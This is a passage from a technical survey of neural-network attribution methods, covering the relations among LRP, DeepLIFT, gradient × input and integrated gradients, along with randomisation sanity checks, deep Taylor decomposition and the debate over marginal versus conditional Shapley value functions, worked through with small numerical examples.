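The other two methods work backwards through the network. ε-LRP is the LRP rule described earlier, in which unit i receives the fraction wᵢⱼaᵢ/zⱼ of unit j's relevance in the next layer. The ε is the small stabilising term in the denominator. DeepLIFT, with the Rescale rule, starts with S(x) − S(x̄) instead of S(x) and uses the fraction wᵢⱼ(aᵢ − āᵢ)/(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ), where bars mark the baseline and the values the network computes on it.

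Neither fraction contains a derivative, but the two rules still follow the pattern of one. Suppose that every unit j in some layer has relevance aⱼmⱼ, where mⱼ is a multiplier. This holds at the output, where the multiplier is 1. If ε is negligible, ε-LRP gives unit i in the layer below

rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼaᵢ/zⱼ) × f(zⱼ)mⱼ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (f(zⱼ)/zⱼ) × mⱼ

So unit i also has relevance aᵢmᵢ, where the multiplier mᵢ is the last sum. The chain rule for ordinary gradients has the same form, but with the slope f′(zⱼ) in place of f(zⱼ)/zⱼ. Repeating this step down to the input shows that ε-LRP multiplies the input by a modified gradient. The same argument works for DeepLIFT with differences from the baseline, and (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) replaces the slope.

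The last column of the table gives each method's score for the single unit ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0.

| Method | Input difference | Slope at each nonlinearity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | x | f′(z) | 2 |
| ε-LRP | x | f(z)/z | 2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | x − x̄ | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | x − x̄ | f′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the path | 1 |

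DeepLIFT's ratio is the average slope of the nonlinearity between its baseline and actual inputs. DeepLIFT therefore averages the slope at each unit separately and multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients multiplies the slopes first and then averages the products. The two methods can give different results in a deep network. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

### The conditions for agreement

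In the one-unit example, z is 1 at the input and −1 at the baseline. The slope at the input and f(z)/z are both 1, so gradient × input and ε-LRP both return 2 × 1 = 2. DeepLIFT's ratio is (1 − 0)/(1 − (−1)) = ½, so it returns 2 × ½ = 1. The slope is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, averaging ½, so integrated gradients also returns 1. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so only DeepLIFT and integrated gradients account for the change correctly. Gradient × input and ε-LRP attribute 2 to the input and leave −1 for the bias.

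*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* shows how abrupt this error can be. The output of a ReLU with a bias of −10 stays at zero until x reaches 10 and then rises gradually. As x passes 10, the gradient × input score for x jumps from 0 to 10, although the output has hardly changed.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved in May 2016 that ε-LRP and gradient × input are equivalent on ReLU networks. The proof now takes one line. With the bias counted and ε negligible, f(z)/z equals the slope of a ReLU, since both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. In November, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) gave another proof, apparently independently, in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. Their proof covers networks with ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several activations. Shrikumar and colleagues state their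 result for all piecewise linear units, which is slightly too broad, because a unit that levels off at 1 has a slope of zero there while f(z)/z remains positive.

ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, as for ReLU and tanh. A zero input then produces zero at every unit, and DeepLIFT's ratio reduces to f(z)/z. On a ReLU network without biases, all four methods coincide for a zero baseline. Integrated gradients joins the others because scaling the input by a positive number leaves every ReLU in the same state, so the gradient stays constant along the path. The bias of −1 is what separates the methods in the example.

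Later work tends to omit these conditions. *Robust Explainability*, a 2021 tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, states that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to gradient × input, without mentioning biases or baselines. The one-unit example refutes this claim. Credit for the 2016 ReLU equivalence has also shifted to later work. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* cites Ancona and colleagues for it.

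ε-LRP and gradient × input coincide as ε approaches zero, but they can differ usefully when ε is larger. Nielsen and colleagues explain that a large ε absorbs weak or contradictory contributions and leaves a sparser heatmap. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), which trains image classifiers to match another network's explanations, prefers ε-LRP for a similar reason, citing earlier experiments in which optimising ε-LRP heatmaps made networks more resistant to misleading backgrounds than optimising gradient × input did.

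### Sigmoids, products and cancelling inputs

A sigmoid unit outputs ½ at z = 0, so the ratio f(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is about ¼. Only ε bounds the ratio, and a few features can end up with nearly all the credit. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores on networks with sigmoid units or softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) proposes a new rule partly to avoid dividing by values close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that computing gradient × input removes this problem for the original rule on a pure ReLU network.

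DeepLIFT instead fails on products of units. Take ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Both factors equal 1, so the output is 1, and the output at a zero baseline is 0. The modified gradient uses ½ for the first ReLU and 1 for the second, and leaves the derivative of the product unchanged. The scores are then 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which add up to 2 rather than the output change of 1. Integrated gradients gives ¾ and ¼, which add up to 1.

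The problem comes more from this formulation of DeepLIFT than from the original idea. The 2016 version had a separate rule for products, which halves both multipliers here and gives ½ and ½. Ancona and colleagues advise against using their formulation on recurrent networks such as LSTMs, whose gates multiply activations together.

Even without products, DeepLIFT and LRP can also violate implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Gradients meet this requirement because they obey the chain rule exactly, but ratios of finite differences do not obey it in general. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5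 and −0.5 for both.

The common form also makes a shared weakness easy to see. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a unit that estimates heart-attack risk as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing. If both are 1, they cancel, as the inputs of max(0, a − b) did under the Rescale rule. The weighted sum is never positive as the inputs rise together from zero, so both symptoms score zero under all four methods. Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the neurons in their fully connected networks took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. Their new method, CAFE, tracks positive and negative influences separately. The 2017 framework deserves little credit for CAFE, which grew out of their theory of conflicts, and DeepLIFT's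 RevealCancel rule had already addressed part of the problem in 2017.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues contributed an evaluation called sensitivity-n, in addition to the five-line TensorFlow shortcut for LRP mentioned earlier. It began with a difference between two methods' results on an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When they deleted pixels in the order of each ranking, the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suspected that occlusion measures pixels one at a time, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of groups of pixels.

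An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness for a zero baseline. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction.

No set of scores can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if the features interact. For the model a × b² at a = 1 and b = 4, removing either feature lowers the output by 16, so each must score 16. Removing both also lowers the output by 16, so the two scores must add up to 16, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues claim that the methods they study all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. Their proof assumes that any non-linear model has two interacting features, but the features in a² + b² do not interact, and occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n there for every n. A single method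 can therefore satisfy it for every n on a non-linear model if the features do not interact, and linearity is needed only for all the methods to do so together.

Since no method can succeed completely, they measured how close each one comes. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the actual drop in output. n ranged up to about 80% of the features, and they averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10), ImageNet photographs and film reviews (IMDB).

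Occlusion did best for very small sets and then declined steadily. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave nearly the same results, except on the recurrent network for reviews, where the product problem arises. ε-LRP fell behind on sigmoid and softplus networks. On a shallow network for film reviews, all methods scored close to 1 for almost every n, which suggests that the network added up the effects of individual words and that context had little influence. Studies of explanation methods rarely produce findings about the network itself, as this one did.

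The measure has two weaknesses. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score leaves the result unchanged. Replacing pixels with zeros also creates images unlike those the network saw in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that the output may fall for that reason alone. This problem is worse here because the experimenters scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey rather than the black of a digit's background.

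The measure passes the adoption test, since Karl Schulz and colleagues used it in 2020 as one of three tests of a new attribution method, and the evaluation toolkit Quantus includes it. But the measure doesn't depend on the modified gradient, even though both came from the same paper. Its definition refers only to scores and outputs, and a comparison between occlusion and integrated gradients would have been enough to suggest it.

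### Guided backpropagation and the randomisation tests

Some popular methods fall outside the formula because they change the backward signal depending on its sign. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets the signal to zero wherever it turns negative at a ReLU. DeconvNet, an older method, does the same but ignores whether the ReLU was active in the forward pass. Both produce much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient, but several groups had noticed that the pictures hardly change when the class being explained changes.

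Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They wrote the three methods as one formula in which the forward ReLU and the clipping of the backward signal can each be turned on or off. They then analysed a three-layer network with random weights, whose filters each cover a small patch of the image. The forward ReLU keeps the filters that roughly match a patch, and averaging enough of them cancels their random differences and leaves the patch itself. Clipping makes all the weights in that average non-negative, so the patch does not cancel out. Guided backpropagation therefore reproduces the input image, whichever class is chosen. With the plain gradient, the weights have both signs and the average is noise.

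Nie and colleagues tested several predictions of the analysis. As predicted, DeconvNet gave noise on the simple network but an image once the network included max-pooling. Small patches should also be easier to recover, because large ones need far more filters, and a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did give a worse picture than a network with only 64 small filters. The argument is less rigorous for trained networks, where it rests on similar weight distributions in one layer, but experiments supported it. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a fur hat, the plain gradient changed greatly but the guided backpropagation result barely changed.

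A few months later, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion without any theory of this kind. Their first test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new heatmap with the original. A heatmap that stays the same cannot help anyone find faults in what the network has learned. Their second test compares the heatmaps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

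Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and a Grad-CAM variant built on it failed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their heatmaps after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input, which makes the image show up in the heatmap whatever the gradient is. The common form implies that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT carry the same risk, since they also multiply by an input difference.

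The randomisation tests, which need no unifying framework, became a routine check. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) has a section on them. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) proposes another unifying view of attribution and uses the layer-by-layer test to support its method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to a newer kind of image network.

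### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critique

Grégoire Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition in 2015 as a theoretical basis for LRP. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point using its value and derivatives there. Deep Taylor decomposition expands each unit's relevance around a root point, which is an input to that unit at which its weighted sum is zero. Input i receives the share wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), where x̃ is the root point. Different root points lead to different LRP rules, so the framework unifies these rules and leaves one free choice, the root point.

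The choice of root point can determine how much of the output is attributed to each input. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so its output is 3. The three root points below give x₁ and x₂ different shares, though each pair of shares adds up to 3. A root point at zero gives 4 and −1. The root point nearest the input is (0.8, 1.6), which gives 2.4 and 0.6. If the root point may differ from the input only where the weight is positive, it is (0.5, 1), and the shares are 3 and 0.

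Kindermans and colleagues argued for using the data to choose the root point. A trained unit's weights must cancel distracting patterns in its input as well as detect a signal, so they need not point in the direction in which the signal varies. They derived two new rules from this and tested them on handwritten digits with added noise. The zero root point, which corresponds to gradient × input, gave crisp heatmaps on clean digits but deteriorated more than the new rules as the noise grew. The comparison was small and visual, but the framework led to methods that nobody had tried. Kindermans and a larger group later developed the approach into PatternAttribution.

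The third choice in the example is the z⁺ rule, which passes back only positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition uses this rule in layers that follow a ReLU, and it is identical to α1β0, a common version of LRP. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that the rule loses information about the later layers.

Under the z⁺ rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues showed that, apart from some special cases, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. For example, if each layer passes two-thirds of a unit's relevance straight down and one-third across to its neighbour, relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.33) after one layer and about (0.51, 0.49) after four. Relevance that starts as (0, 1) becomes about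 (0.49, 0.51) after four layers. The heatmaps for two different classes are then almost the same, even though the last layers distinguish the classes.

Sixt and colleagues measured this by sending two random vectors back through a network and comparing their directions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the methods with altered backward rules made the two vectors align almost perfectly. PatternAttribution did too, though the researchers could not prove that it must. Under the α1β0 rule, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical.

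Basic LRP and DeepLIFT did not converge in this way. Sixt and colleagues used the 2016 equivalence to explain the LRP result. On these networks, basic LRP is gradient × input, and the gradient does not converge. The equivalence therefore helped explain why two similar-looking versions of LRP behave differently. DeepLIFT does not converge because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance mix. Their theory implied that DeepLIFT would converge without this mixing, and it did when they removed it. That is a new consequence in the full sense, because the theory identified the cause of a failure and predicted the result of an experiment. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT's heatmaps change when the network's weights are randomised.

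In 2022, Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf showed that deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient × input if the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input, but can justify any explanation if the root points may vary with the input. This generalizes the weakness of the three root points above, and it means the framework never supplied the support that users of LRP had cited it for.

### Theory and tests compared

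Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the randomisation tests depend too much on the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network may correctly highlight the digit. One could then learn nothing about the method from similar heatmaps for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld trained new networks on tasks where only one of several objects is relevant, such as pairs of photographs in which an espresso determines the label and a baboon does not. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed the test.

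Yona and Greenfeld's result weakens the general criticism of guided backpropagation, but it is compatible with the theory. Nie and colleagues had found that a network's trained convolutional layers, the ones built from small filters, determine which image patches remain in the heatmap, so training those layers to ignore baboons should change the heatmap. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas the failure that Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues describe appears when one compares heatmaps for different classes from the same network. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a coding error in the original tests had kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps unchanged even when the early layers were randomized.

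The tests were easier to adopt, but the theories gave a more durable explanation of what goes wrong. The 2017 framework of Ancona and colleagues added little to the tests or the theories. It excludes guided backpropagation by design, and it groups methods by the slope they use, but the failures come from discarding negative signals.

### Taylor expansions with interaction terms

In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) expand the whole network as a Taylor series around the input and keep the higher-order terms, which earlier Taylor accounts had dropped. They assign each term only to the features in it, whether it contains one feature or several. They rewrote fourteen attribution methods in this scheme.

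For the model a × b² at a = 1 and b = 4, the output falls by 16 when both features are set to a baseline of zero. In the Taylor expansion of this fall, the terms in a alone contribute 16, the terms in b alone contribute 32 − 16 = 16, and the mixed terms contribute −32 + 16 = −16. Gradient × input uses only the first-order terms, so it attributes 16 to a and 32 to b. Occlusion uses all the single-feature terms and gives 16 and 16. The Shapley value adds half of the mixed terms to each feature's own terms, so both features get 8. Integrated gradients instead divides each mixed term in proportion to the exponents, which gives 5⅓ and 10⅔.

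One expansion thus accounts for four sets of scores that otherwise look unrelated, and it shows that they disagree because they treat curvature and interactions differently. The modified gradient cannot account for all four, because occlusion and the Shapley value do not come from a single backward pass.

Deng and colleagues also derive three principles for a good attribution: small approximation error, correct assignment of the terms, and an unbiased baseline. They report that methods following more of these principles did better on MNIST and ImageNet. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because several of the fourteen methods are closely related and coincide under the conditions described above, so they are not fourteen independent cases. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, the 2023 paper described earlier, again covers fourteen methods.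 Its main gain over the product of input and gradient is a clearer account of interactions, which consolidates earlier work rather than adding a new method.

The expansion also fits ReLU networks poorly. Around x = 2, ReLU(x − 1) is a straight line, and extending that line to x = 0 gives −1, where the true output is 0. Higher-order terms cannot correct this error because they are all zero. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply directly to ReLU networks and suggest replacing each ReLU with a softplus, but the analysis then describes a smoothed copy of the network.

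## Feature removal as a common principle, from 2019

The value function that Lundberg and Lee chose for SHAP was hard to compute, so their software used a simpler rule for unknown features. From 2019, several groups disputed which rule was right. Lundberg and Lee then helped build a framework that treats the rule as one of three free choices and covers 26 explanation methods.

### Two answers for a copied feature

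The model f = x₁ returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both have mean zero. For the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1.

Marginal removal replaces an unknown feature with values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are. Conditional removal uses only values that occur together with the known ones. If S is the set of known features and X is a random data point, the two value functions are

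marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Many papers call them interventional and observational.

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules disagree only when x₂ alone is known. Marginal removal then leaves x₁ at its average of 0, while under conditional removal x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. With the marginal rule, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

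The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output on every input that can occur. Conditional removal assigns the two inputs attributions of ½ and ½ in all three models. Marginal removal assigns 1 and 0 for the model x₁, 0 and 1 for x₂, and ½ and ½ for the average. Marginal removal therefore distinguishes models that no real data could distinguish, while conditional removal cannot show which input a model uses. Much of the dispute is about which of these drawbacks matters more.

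### The case for marginal removal

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that conditional removal can give credit to a feature the model never uses, as it does to x₂ above. They trained a linear model on data from 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relied on a feature its developers had left out.

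They also found that conditional removal is very sensitive to sparse data. If no other patient shares any of one patient's exact values, any single feature is enough to identify that patient. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature equal credit, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar patients helps, but it requires deciding how similar they must be. This objection applies to estimates taken directly from a finite sample, and a fitted model of the feature distribution can avoid it.

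Their claim that conditional removal violates linearity is less convincing. Their example explains y² using only the feature y, x using only the feature x, and y² + x using both. The score of y falls from about 22.5 for y² to 13.25 for y² + x. But if both features are included in all three explanations, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires. The example instead shows that the scores depend on which features the analyst includes.

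In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Dominik Janzing and two colleagues at Amazon argued that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are related in the world. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set it to its value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as in a controlled experiment. In Judea Pearl's notation the result is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], which equals the marginal expectation. Calculating it requires no knowledge of causal relations in the world. On this view, SHAP's software was right to use the marginal expectation, its theory was wrong to call for the conditional one, and researchers who tried to approximate the conditional expectation more closely were making SHAP worse. According to a footnote, SHAP's explainer for trees had meanwhile changed accordingly.

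### Problems with either rule

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a "catch-22". Marginal removal requires the model's output on inputs that cannot occur, such as (−1, 1) in the copied-feature example. That is harmless for f = x₁, but a trained model may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data. The paper cites an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attacker's model discriminates illegally on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

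Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but with d features it requires a conditional distribution for each of 2ᵈ subsets, which analysts usually have to estimate with additional models. Adding a redundant feature also changes the scores. For example, suppose f = a × b, where a and b are independent with mean zero, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Neither feature alone changes the expected output, and together they raise it to 1, so each gets ½. If c, an exact copy of b, is added as a feature, the score of a rises to ⅔, and b and c get ⅙ each. Two auditors who disagree about whether c is a separate feature would therefore report different scores for the same model.

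Asymmetric Shapley values can remove the copy's share. If c is known to be an effect of b, only orders in which b precedes c count, and c gets zero. Kumar and colleagues write that the other scores then match those computed without c, but in this example they do not. With the three permitted orders weighted equally, a still gets ⅔ and b gets ⅓. They object more broadly that the scores depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst has.

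### True to the model or to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each rule suits a different purpose. Marginal values describe a particular model, and conditional values describe relationships in the data. The paper tests one use of each kind. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, were co-authors, so they no longer defended one rule for every use.

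For the first test, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to predict loan defaults from LendingClub data. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default much faster. This result was guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. The test therefore illustrates what marginal scores measure but gives no independent evidence for them.

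The second test used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. Marginal scores also spread the credit when the model was an elastic net, a linear model that keeps more of the correlated genes. A researcher who wants to learn about the data could therefore change the model and keep using marginal scores.

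Other researchers proposed alternatives to both rules. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the values depend on why the features are correlated. They equal the marginal values if the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional values if the features influence each other in a cycle. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) sought a compromise between the two rules, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) again calls for causal context. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026) still described the choice of rule as "a source of controversy".

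### What the uniqueness theorem settled

The uniqueness theorem behind SHAP applies only after someone has fixed a value function, so it doesn't determine which of the two rules to use. One of Shapley's axioms assigns zero to a player who adds nothing. Under conditional removal, v rises from 0 to 1 when x₂ becomes known, so the scores ½ and ½ satisfy the axiom for the value function even though the model ignores x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi made this point, as did Janzing and colleagues.

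Sundararajan and Najmi tried to restore uniqueness by stating axioms about the model itself. Their method, Baseline Shapley, sets every unknown feature to its baseline value. They used 1999 theorems about cost sharing to prove that it is the only method with a given list of properties. But integrated gradients is also the only method that satisfies its own list, which differs in one property.

The axioms for Baseline Shapley include demand monotonicity. If a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. The axioms for integrated gradients include proportionality instead. If the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the inputs. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with a zero baseline, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, and integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add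 up to the model's output, 216. The theorem settled how to divide credit for a fixed value function, leaving disagreement over the value function, the baseline and the additional axioms.

Some criticisms apply whichever removal rule one uses. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a logical definition of relevance and proves that Shapley values for Boolean functions can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The proof weights all values of the unknown features equally. This makes the features independent, so marginal and conditional removal give the same result.

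### Twenty-six methods from three choices

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies explanation methods by three choices, one of which is the disputed rule. The first is how to remove features, which determines F(x_S), the model's output when only the features in the subset S are known. The second is which behaviour to explain, which turns F into a number u(S) for every subset, such as the prediction or the negative of the loss (the loss measures the model's error). The third is how to summarise these numbers, of which there are 2ᵈ for d features, as one score per feature or a short list of influential features.

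| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Effect of removing one feature |
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Loss over the dataset | Effect of removing one feature |
| SAGE | Conditional | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |

The permutation test, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one feature across the dataset and measures how much the model's errors grow. SAGE divides a model's overall predictive performance among its features. Kernel SHAP and the permutation test remove features in the same way, though they look unrelated.

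The framework allows fourteen kinds of removal, six behaviours and eight summaries, or 672 combinations, so it is not surprising that 26 methods fit. The definition of removal does exclude some techniques, because it requires that F not depend on the values of the removed features. Two popular techniques fail this condition. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, and LIME for tabular data draws replacements that depend on the original value. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this but still count methods that use these techniques among the 26.

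The workshop version, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, states that "every empty position represents a viable new explanation method", but the copied-feature example suggests that some do not.

| Removal | Remove one feature | Include one feature | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

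Under conditional removal, removing either feature changes nothing because its value can be inferred from the other. Both features then score zero, although together they determine the output. So although the three choices are independent in the formalism, some combinations give misleading explanations.

Covert and colleagues also used the framework to make new observations about LIME. They showed that its regression, without a complexity penalty, returns different known scores depending on how it weights the subsets of features. Weighting only the full input and the inputs with one feature missing gives the effect of removing each feature. Equal weights for all subsets give the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but averages a feature's contributions equally over all subsets. Like the Shapley kernel result, the Banzhaf result rests on an older theorem, which Hammer and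 Holzman proved in 1992.

### The test of 80 combinations

Covert and colleagues implemented 80 combinations and counted 68 as new. They used three tasks: predicting income from census data with an ensemble of decision trees, recognising handwritten digits with a 14-layer network, and classifying breast tumours with logistic regression on 100 genes from 510 patients. To approximate conditional removal, they trained a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the first model's predictions when some features are missing.

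On the census task, they compared explanations for 256 people. Drawing the unknown features jointly from the data gave almost the same results as drawing them independently, while default values and uniformly distributed values gave very different results from the other kinds of removal. On average, the surrogate came closest to the results of training a separate model for every subset of features, but it occasionally made large errors.

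The digit experiment removed pixels from 100 images in order of importance and measured the average loss along the way. A higher score is better because it means removing the pixels hurt the model's predictions more. The table compares two explanations that both use Shapley values.

| How the test removes pixels | Explanation that removes pixels with zeros | Explanation that removes pixels with the surrogate |
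|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| New network trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 |

The ranking reverses when the test removes pixels differently. Covert and colleagues conclude that such tests favour explanations that remove features the same way the tests do. They mention sensitivity-n, which replaces features with zeros and so favours methods such as occlusion. This is the most useful result of the experiments, because many published comparisons of explanation methods rely on such tests. It also follows from the framework, which separates the removal rule from the rest of the method.

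The results for the new combinations gave less reason to search for them. On the digits, the surrogate with Shapley values did best overall. This pairing is roughly LossSHAP, an existing method that applies SHAP to the loss on one example. For the tumours, Covert and colleagues trained new models on the 1 to 20 top-ranked genes, and the same pairing, now roughly SAGE, did best. A new combination, which used the surrogate and scored each gene by the average of u(S) over subsets that include it, did about as well on the tumours.

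There is little sign that any of the 68 came into use. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, list many removal-based methods and credit none of them to these experiments. They also list SFIMP, a 2019 method that combines marginal removal, loss over the dataset and Shapley values. Covert and colleagues tested the same combination on the tumour data without recognising it as an existing method, so at least one of the 68 seems to have been published already.

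Covert and colleagues wrote in the workshop paper that the connections between methods potentially raise "questions about the degree of novelty in recent work", though they believed each method could still offer conceptual or computational advantages. Their table supports the concern, since many methods differ from another method in only one of the three choices, and two feature-selection methods, L2X and REAL-X, share all three. But L2X and REAL-X give different explanations because they train their surrogates differently, so a shared description can omit a difference that matters in practice.

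### The information-theoretic result

Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal because it is the only rule consistent with both the model and the data distribution, a reason that the earlier dispute had not emphasised. Conditional removal averages the model's output f over the unknown features, weighted by how likely their values are given the known ones. If f(x) is the model's probability for an outcome given all the features, then by the laws of probability, its probability given only some of them must be this average. This short proof also makes the other rules' assumptions explicit. Replacing features with default values, for example, is consistent only if the features always take those values.

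Their main result concerns what u(S) measures. If a classifier is optimal and its loss is cross-entropy, then under conditional removal the negative of the average loss is

u(S) = −H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S) − H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome Y, and the mutual information I(Y; X_S) is how much the known features reduce it. SAGE then divides the information that the features carry about the outcome. In the copied-feature example either feature alone carries all of it, so each gets half.

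The result requires both conditional removal and an optimal model, and Covert and colleagues admit that the second condition rarely holds. All optimal models for a task make the same predictions, so they all get the same explanation, which describes the data rather than the particular model. Someone looking for a model's mistakes cannot assume that the model is optimal. The result is more useful for methods such as L2X, which compare the model's output from some features with its output from all of them. These methods measure information about the model's own output, so they do not need an optimal model.

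Earlier papers had given similar interpretations for individual methods, including L2X and SAGE. Covert and colleagues extended them to every behaviour in the framework. The extension is a new theorem, but a modest one, since most of it follows from standard identities once the two conditions hold.

### SAGE and FastSHAP

Covert and colleagues introduced SAGE before the removal framework, earlier in 2020, together with a smaller unification of methods that rate features over a whole dataset. SAGE takes its Shapley values and conditional value function from SHAP, and a feature's SAGE score is the average of its LossSHAP scores. The later framework offered a practical way to compute SAGE, using surrogates that approximate conditional removal, which did not exist when SAGE appeared. Frye and colleagues had separately proposed the same kind of surrogate in 2020, so this improvement would probably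 have arrived without the framework.

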